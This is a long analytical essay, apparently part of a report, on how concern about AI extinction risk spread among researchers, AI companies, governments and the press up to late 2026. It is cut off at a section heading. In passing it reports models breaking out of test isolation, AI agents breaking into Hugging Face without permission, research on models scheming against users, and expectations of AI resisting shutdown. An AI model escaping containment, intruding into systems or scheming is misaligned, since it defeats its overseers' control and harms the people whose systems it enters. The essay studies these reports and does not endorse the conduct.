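AI researchers had discussed safety in public before 2023. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) identifies the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from a second conference, held at Asilomar, California, in 2017. But those principles were general, and signing them did not amount to saying that AI might kill everyone. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers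 who focused on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion of them to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

The distrust arose partly because few members of the early institutes had a background in technical AI research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on which modern AI is based, so their views were about as strong an elite cue as the field could offer. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio signed a public call for a pause in AI development and Hinton resigned from Google, citing his growing concern about the risks.

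Leading AI scientists disagreed about the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at practically zero. Someone who defers to the most eminent scientists would still have to decide which of them to believe.

### How an open letter works

Suppose ten researchers privately fear extinction from AI, but each would say so in public only if at least five colleagues did the same. All ten stay silent, and each takes the others' silence as disagreement. If an organiser then collects their signatures in private and publishes them together, nobody has to go first. Each signatory learns that nine colleagues share the fear, and an eleventh researcher who was nervous about speaking now risks less by doing so.

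None of the ten has changed their mind. A sudden wave of signatures can therefore reflect old concern that people had kept to themselves, so it isn't good evidence that many people changed their minds. In the introduction to its 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the succinct statement was meant to overcome this obstacle.

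The main letters differ a good deal in what they asked for.

| Letter | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Musk, Bengio and other prominent figures | A pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Heavy news coverage, but no pause |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, heads of the top AI companies, hundreds of professors | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | More coverage, and more grants for policy work |
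| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio and public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Companies carried on |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio | An international oversight body, isolation of models during tests, independent supervision and a register of incidents | A European commissioner replied that EU law was already sufficient |

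The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction but not the pause letter or the statement on superintelligence. The statement on extinction was a single sentence and did not commit them to any specific action. A short, general statement is easier to sign, but it also hides disagreement. For example, a professor who wants a ban and a chief executive who wants to build superintelligence first can both sign it honestly.

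The signatories of the October 2026 letter wanted companies to cut off models from outside networks during testing, which a person could support out of ordinary concern for computer security. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that models breaking out of isolation had directly prompted the letter, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. LeCun, who did not sign, called the same incidents engineering failures and said they were not evidence of an existential threat. The letter's main demands make sense on either view, so its 400 signatories did not necessarily all believe in extinction risk.

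By then the support had spread well beyond scientists. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Pause AI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement in favour of keeping people in charge of AI. Unions have other reasons to want people in charge, so their endorsement is again weak evidence of what they think about extinction. Another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July.

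### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone down their language in the press to sound sensible. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that one of his posts received 24 million views within about two days, and that staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI then added their own warnings. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

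The wave of statements looks much like the example of the ten researchers, except that employees risk more than professors do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting some projects. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Coxon had given up his job, which makes his stated fears more believable, but his account of what executives say in private is still one person's testimony.

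Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

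Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more alarmed in November, when he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", that people might lose control of it, and that safety probably required the whole industry to depart from its default path, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

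A company loses little by admitting evaluators on its own, but one that slows down alone falls behind, so each company has a reason to endorse a slower pace and wait for the others. Mancur Olson saw the same problem in social movements, though here the participants are few and very rich rather than many and poor. The exchange of September 2026 shows that company heads were willing to state the concern and accept some oversight. An agreement on the pace of development would have been much stronger evidence of how highly they ranked the concern. Some critics regard the warnings as marketing, which Coxon expressly denied.

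### Where expert support stops

The signers of the open letters selected themselves, so the letters are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Surveys are better evidence, though still imprecise. In the largest, which the research group AI Impacts sent to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent.

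For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

Field found that 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both. The two opinions are consistent, and the overlap suggests that "should be concerned" is easy to agree with. Field also found that 42 per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

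The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off if it misbehaves. The other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent and develop a drive for self-preservation. The first group tended to know less about safety research. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than oneself, 15 per cent thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

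Many respondents barely knew the terms used in the research. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's argument relies. But in his detailed results, 21 per cent knew at least a fair amount about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. He suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

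There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion (the square of the correlation). Second, much of the link may come from the ten or so safety researchers, who knew the terms best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated.

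Concern about AI risk may also lead people to read about it. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read the arguments than people who find it silly, and the same pattern could appear even if the arguments were wrong. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after reading, but he could not establish that the passages had any effect. A five-minute extract is a weak test of how knowing the literature well would affect people's views.

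Field himself raises the objection that experts interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. At most about 85 people, or 8 per cent of those he emailed, agreed that researchers should be concerned, and the opinions of the other thousand or so are unknown. He reported the results separately for academics, industry staff and safety researchers, but this doesn't solve the problem, since the academics who replied may not be typical of academics in general.

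More recent evidence points to wider concern. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is a stronger position than agreeing that one's colleagues should be concerned, but people can also reach it through worries about hacking or jobs.

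Some of the remaining sceptics know the safety literature well. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now at the AI Now Institute, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, and says that concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her example, reported in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, is the use of unreliable AI models in running nuclear systems.

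### Did money manufacture the consensus?

Some critics think that the apparent agreement among experts is largely a product of donor funding. A small group of funders supported the institutes that developed the arguments, the programmes that trained new researchers, some organisations that test AI models and some journalism about those models. The research on expert opinion has similar ties. Field carried out his survey while on a Cambridge fellowship for AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the same fellowship.

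People inside the field have made narrower versions of the complaint. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model by studying its internal workings, was popular because of the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Another group of researchers warned that most papers claiming to find AI systems scheming against their users came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community. They thought this risked groupthink, although they took the danger of scheming seriously.

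These examples are good evidence that money affects which questions people study, but it is harder to show that money created the belief in extinction risk. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had the main arguments before any large donor arrived, and Krueger says most academics still treated the subject as fringe through years of generous grants. Opinion shifted noticeably only after ChatGPT made rapid progress in AI visible to everyone. If grants had been enough to persuade academics, their opinion would probably have shifted sooner.

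Many of the late converts also had little to gain from these donors. Hinton was a famous scientist in his seventies when he left a job at Google to speak freely. Bengio is a less clear case, because donors from the AI safety community have supported his research, but his reputation and career did not depend on them. Most of the 400 scientists who signed the letter of October 2026 presumably had no funding from them, though nobody seems to have checked.

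Money most plausibly played a large but indirect part. By the time AI alarmed people like Hinton, donors had spent years paying for the development of arguments, a trained staff and organisations ready to circulate a statement. McCarthy and Zald would have expected this of any successful movement. The funding has no bearing on whether the arguments are correct, but it does make the number of people who hold the view weaker evidence than if they had all reached it independently, since some learned the case for concern from the same courses and forums.

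The amounts may soon become much larger. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). By then its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The promised shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The co-founders have not said how much will go to AI safety, and the value of the whole gift depends on the share price. But 1 per cent of that $112 billion would be about twice what Coefficient Giving and its predecessor are known to have spent on the field, and it would come from people who run one of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise.

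## How governments and parties took up or refused the concern

An AI company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but a government can make all the companies in its territory slow down. Neither Britain nor the United States had done so by the end of 2026, although leading politicians in both countries had said that AI might threaten humanity. Political scientists have a theory of how governments move from such statements to drastic action, and why they often don't.

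### Securitisation

*Securitisation* is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. The theory is mainly the work of Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, whose definition Stritzel (2007) quotes. In this process, someone with authority declares that an issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation. If an audience whose consent matters accepts the claim, measures that would normally be unacceptable become possible. A speaker who fails to persuade the audience has only made a "securitising move".

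If a president told Congress that a model in training could escape control and kill everyone, and Congress believed him, it might let soldiers close a data centre without waiting for a court. If Congress thought he was exaggerating, the company would continue training the model.

How people respond to a danger depends on more than its size. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Deogin (2024) imagines a country that builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a realistic option.

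Governments can treat a danger as a threat, which needs an enemy and an emergency, or as a risk to manage with safety margins and routine supervision. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, call these threat-based and risk-based securitisation. They labelled passages by theme in 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3 per cent of the labels concerned regulation and 1.6 per cent militarisation. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3 per cent concerned regulation and 10.7 per cent militarisation, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Because the texts were hand-picked, the study can show that both styles exist in Washington, but not how common each is.

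Many proposals for governing AI don't need securitisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and airlines already have to report test results to regulators. But they think a government would probably need securitisation to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability.

Scholars disagree about when securitisation has succeeded. In the original theory, it succeeds only if extraordinary measures follow. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, objects that this lets scholars set the standard, when the theory implies that the officials involved should set it. Neither Britain nor the United States has securitised extinction from AI by the original standard, though Britain may have come close in 2023 by a looser one.

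### Sears on threats to all humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers to the whole species. He used the term *macrosecuritisation* for attempts to treat something as a threat to a group larger than one state, such as humanity. In the abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that the outcome of such attempts depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world government can act on humanity's behalf.

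Leaders of rival powers hear two competing accounts of the danger. In one, the technology endangers everyone, so states should restrain themselves together. In the other, the danger is that a rival country might get the technology first, and where this fear is greater, the powers race. Sears thought that which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what leaders themselves believe.

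Sears studied the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. Rivalry does not always prevent states from cooperating. Deogin's summary of Sears describes the responses to the ozone hole, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes.

One weakness of the theory is that Sears defined failure as a response too weak to reduce or neutralise the danger, so anyone who thinks the danger is tiny will see no failure to explain. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations of failure over nuclear weapons and climate change unconvincing. They look instead at ideas about time, since calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time could run out.

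Policies that governments adopt out of national self-interest can also protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of the United States, which ended its biological weapons programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries and so made an attack less likely anywhere. Similarly, a government that made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies would also keep those models from terrorists.

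Other critics worry about what would happen if macrosecuritisation worked. Wæver warned that states may use talk of security to expand their own power. Hobson and Corry (2023) replied to Sears in *Existential security*, asking whether his proposed policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

### Britain in 2023

Britain was a relatively easy place for the concern to start gaining government support. In one of his papers, Sears counted only China, Russia and the United States as great powers, because only they had capabilities of their own that could threaten all of humanity. Britain had little prospect of winning a race to superintelligence, so its leaders gave up less by describing AI as everyone's problem.

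In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. In June his government chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Another investor, Matt Clifford, helped prepare an international summit. Both advisers knew the AI companies well and could explain the argument for concern to ministers in person.

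Sunak made his clearest statement about the risk in a speech on 26 October. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he repeated the Center for AI Safety's comparison of this threat to human survival with pandemics and nuclear war. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, said Britain would not rush to regulate, and did not ask for exceptional powers.

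The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Like the one-sentence statement company heads had signed in May, the declaration was easy to sign because it set no binding limits. The most lasting result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. European leaders were using similar language at the time. Bareis and Ackerl think the idea of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy, and they cite what Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said in September 2023.

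The emphasis changed after Labour won the July 2024 election. The party had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but ministers delayed the bill. In January 2025 they adopted a plan to attract data centres and spread the use of AI through the economy. The following month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the next major summit, in Paris. Ministers also renamed the institute the AI Security Institute that month and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

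The main argument against stricter rules was that they would slow growth, and ministers could make it without denying that AI might be dangerous. Sears's account doesn't fit this case very well, because Britain was competing for investment more than for supremacy over an enemy. The institute went on testing models for dangerous abilities, so the government had not dropped the concern entirely.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

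Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, asked for far more than Sunak had. On 3 September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that a court could dissolve an offending company, and that the United States would have to pursue international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

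Sanders's argument closely follows the steps of the theory. "AI is an existential threat to humanity. It must be treated as such," he said in the press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Humanity is the thing to protect, Congress is the audience, and the bill's penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

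It is hard to define what the bill would ban. The sponsors' summary describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more concrete criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to keep running when a person tries to shut it down, and to enter secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had already done the last of these in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. Depending on how the criteria combine, the ban might cover systems that few people would call superintelligent.

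Most of the other proposals were narrower, and members of both parties sponsored them. The table draws on Crowell & Moring, on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and on Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article critical of the bills it describes.

| Proposal | Leading sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
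| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until federal rules exist |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down |
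| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal standards body write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers give the Energy Department details of their models before release; allow nationalisation in extreme cases |

The FRONTIER Act combines the two styles that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe. Companies would normally face audits and paperwork, and the exceptional power could be used only if the commerce secretary found a catastrophe imminent. Legislators can vote for this without deciding how likely extinction is, which may help explain why the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November.

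### Who refused, and why

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. He dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". WLRN also quotes him asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, apparently to suggest that their motives were suspect. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, he wrote the same day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

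Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, instead told CNN that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, and that losing it would endanger all Americans. He followed the pattern Sears described, answering one claim about survival with another, in which China was the threat to Americans.

Some politicians also refused the concern because they distrusted the people raising it. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reported that Republicans in Congress were growing suspicious of the tech companies' motives. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a hearing on 30 September that he did not know whether AI was an existential threat. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he objected that the executives giving the warnings also wanted an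 exemption from antitrust law and a part in writing the rules. He wanted to make them pay for the damage their AI agents cause, and he wanted prosecutors to charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to build safeguards.

Hawley's case shows that a politician can distrust the people raising the concern and still want tougher laws. His distrust made him more willing to punish companies, though less willing to discuss extinction. Johnson's argument, by contrast, is a reason to oppose almost any rule that slows American developers.

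Sears's theory explains Johnson best. Trump also presented AI as a contest that America must not lose, but by using the word "hoax" he denied the danger altogether, so he had nothing to weigh against competition with China. The theory can accommodate this because leaders' beliefs are one of its three variables, but the explanation then depends less on rivalry. Trump might have rejected the concern even if China had no AI industry. He also had an economic reason. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that he sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market.

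### Voluntary measures and talks with China

The Trump administration accepted some oversight, as long as it was voluntary. In early August it introduced an optional security review for advanced models before their release. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord called for internal and external auditors to assess safety and left room for later regulation, though Trump spoke of "self-policing". A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment, a much weaker penalty than under the Sanders bill, which could shut a company down.

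Four days before the accord, after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, the Trump administration had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These talks are evidence against the view that rivalry rules out cooperation, but much weaker evidence against Sears, who was explaining why states fail to take extraordinary action. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 to avoid accidental war, and both went on building missiles. An agreement to limit training or inspect each other's data centres would be stronger evidence against him.

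*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official language in the United States, the European Union and China, and reports that all three describe AI threats in similar terms but govern AI in very different ways. US officials, for example, tend to treat threats as probabilities that agencies and markets can manage. Two governments could therefore agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still disagree widely about what to do.

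### After the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). This gave them control of committees, hearings and subpoenas from January 2027, but not the power to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The law firm Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), expected the party to fall short of both thresholds.

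One AI-related measure did move quickly. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had identified electricity costs as the only AI problem Congress could plausibly act on before the elections. Senators from both parties could support protecting households from these costs without taking a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

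The election also brought in members who want much stricter rules. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, proposed banning both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable AI systems. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, planned a bill to prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards are in place. Maria Cantwell, likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, preferred independent audits before release and enforceable standards, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Committees can make such requests without Trump's signature, and hearings may be the Democrats' most useful tool.

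The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Like its British counterpart, it no longer has "safety" in its name, although a new name is weak evidence of what the staff do. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask about the centre's mission, staffing and independence.

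In early December Sanders said that AI development should be considered a national emergency. The Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could make it into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats fit their proposals to the White House's March legislative framework, which asked Congress to protect children and intellectual property, keep electricity prices down, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these goals addresses extinction, the risk that worries Sanders most, so Democrats who took Daniels's advice might get a law signed that leaves it out.

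### Is it a partisan issue?

Politicians are divided by party over the most drastic remedy. Sanders, Casar and Khanna, who support it, are all on the Democratic side, while the Republican president and speaker opposed even much milder action. Voters are less divided. The September poll that The Blaze reported found similar levels of fear on both sides and a somewhat wider gap in support for a pause.

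Below the leadership, Republicans disagree about the risks of AI. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) cited a report by the news channel MS NOW that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took these risks seriously. That is about one in twenty of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, but many of the others may never have been asked, and "the risks of AI" can also mean hacking or job losses. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, went further than most and called for a special session on AI. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reported that Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, had agreed to speak at the same Washington conference as Sanders.

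Democrats are not united either. Some want tougher safety reviews or compulsory reporting, but not a ban. Reason compared bills from both parties in April and found that Republican bills were more likely to regulate the AI models themselves, while Democratic ones tended to target people who misuse them. Hawley's plan to let the government take over dangerous models was more drastic than most Democratic proposals at the time. The partisan divide over a slowdown may therefore come more from Trump's position than from any older difference in principle, and it could change under another Republican leader.

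Public statements are a poor guide to what legislators privately believe, and systematic evidence is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys from 2022 and 2023. Local officials don't vote on federal bills, and they answered well before the incidents and warnings of 2026. A survey of national legislators would need to ask separately whether they think extinction is possible, how much priority they give it and what they would vote for. Hawley's answers would differ greatly from Sanders's, even where both want new laws.

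A recorded vote would be better evidence of how far Republicans will go against the president. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on their AI bill. Every senator would then have to choose publicly between the bill and Trump's position.

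## What news coverage and expert warnings do to public concern

Most voters have only the news to tell them how dangerous an AI model is, whereas a senator can summon the company that built it. Voters' views of the danger therefore depend partly on which events editors cover and for how long.

### From an incident to a worry

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's billing system. The public may never hear about it, because the hospital may keep it quiet or editors may choose to run other stories. If one outlet reports it, others may follow or ignore it. If they cover it for a week, someone who follows the news will hear about it repeatedly, and AI will come to mind sooner when a pollster asks her which issues matter. But she may worry only about hospitals' computer security, rather than about AI.

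Researchers know most about the last step, how heavy coverage affects the importance people give an issue. McCombs and Shaw could show only a correlation in 1968. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes later Swedish research by Shehata and Strömbäck, who found that the public came to see issues as more important over time when the news covered them more. They found no such effect for issues that got little coverage. An occasional article about extinction may therefore have very little effect, while weeks of front-page coverage could have a large one. Some political scientists doubt that the effect is still large in the United States, where people can choose channels that suit their existing views.

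### How much coverage is about extinction

Until late 2024, extinction was a small part of the news about AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an OpenAI model to find the articles that reported harms from AI, 16,312 from 27 countries, and to sort the harms into categories. About half of these articles covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3 per cent of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers could download.

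These figures are rough. In a test against human judgments, the model put about 15 per cent of the harms into plainly wrong categories. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers from downloading about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented. But the true share would have to be several times higher than 7.2 per cent for extinction to be a leading subject.

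Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8). This is a little surprising, because in the ABC poll of October 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. But the articles are at least two years older than the poll, and Trump called the danger a hoax in between, so partisan attitudes may have changed.

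*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries. It uses a more accurate classifier than their earlier study but has no separate category for extinction. The closest category, failures and limitations in the safety of AI systems, accounted for 20 per cent of the American articles that reported harms. Within this category, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humanity or escaping control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable chatbots with crude safeguards. They also differed over misuse, which in right-leaning outlets included the government using its power to make AI "woke".

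Bruinsma and her or his colleagues' Swedish study is much smaller, but people read every text.

Leading Swedish newspapers published 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023, and Bruinsma and colleagues judged that 74 of them were really about it. Long-term risk was central to 11 of the 74, short-term risk to 31, and neither to the other 32. Most of the growth after ChatGPT's release came from pieces about short-term risk. The long-term category included any hypothetical danger, so at most 15 per cent of the 74 were about extinction.

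| Study | Material | Category closest to extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI, 2000–2023 | Hypothetical or existential risk | 15% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting harms, 2022–2024 | Existential risks | 7% |
| Allaham and colleagues, US outlets only | 7,893 articles reporting harms, 2022–2024 | Safety failures and limitations | 20% |

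Article counts give a front-page story and a paragraph on page 14 equal weight. If editors gave extinction more prominence than other harms, these shares would understate how much readers noticed it. All three counts also stop well before the events of 2026.

### Experts as amplifiers

*Social amplification of risk* is risk researchers' term for how people and organisations strengthen or weaken a warning as they pass it on. Neri and Cozman applied the idea to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020). They found that people who linked AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this link became popular after the last quarter of 2014. No disaster had happened, and Neri and Cozman traced the change to public statements by experts. Around that time, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could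 end mankind.

Twitter users in those years were probably more interested in technology than most newspaper readers, which may be why extinction was much more prominent there than in the later news articles. Neri and Cozman also did not reconstruct how the messages spread between users. Their evidence fits the view that experts drove the alarm, but it can't show how much of that alarm would have arisen anyway in the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

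A few experts can produce much of the news coverage of long-term AI risk. In Swedish newspapers, academics wrote 8 of the 11 pieces on the subject, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other 3. One mathematician wrote 4 of the 11. No politician, campaign group or computer scientist wrote any, although computer scientists were the largest academic group and wrote 13 pieces on short-term risk. Readers could easily have mistaken this coverage for a broad movement among scientists.

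### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

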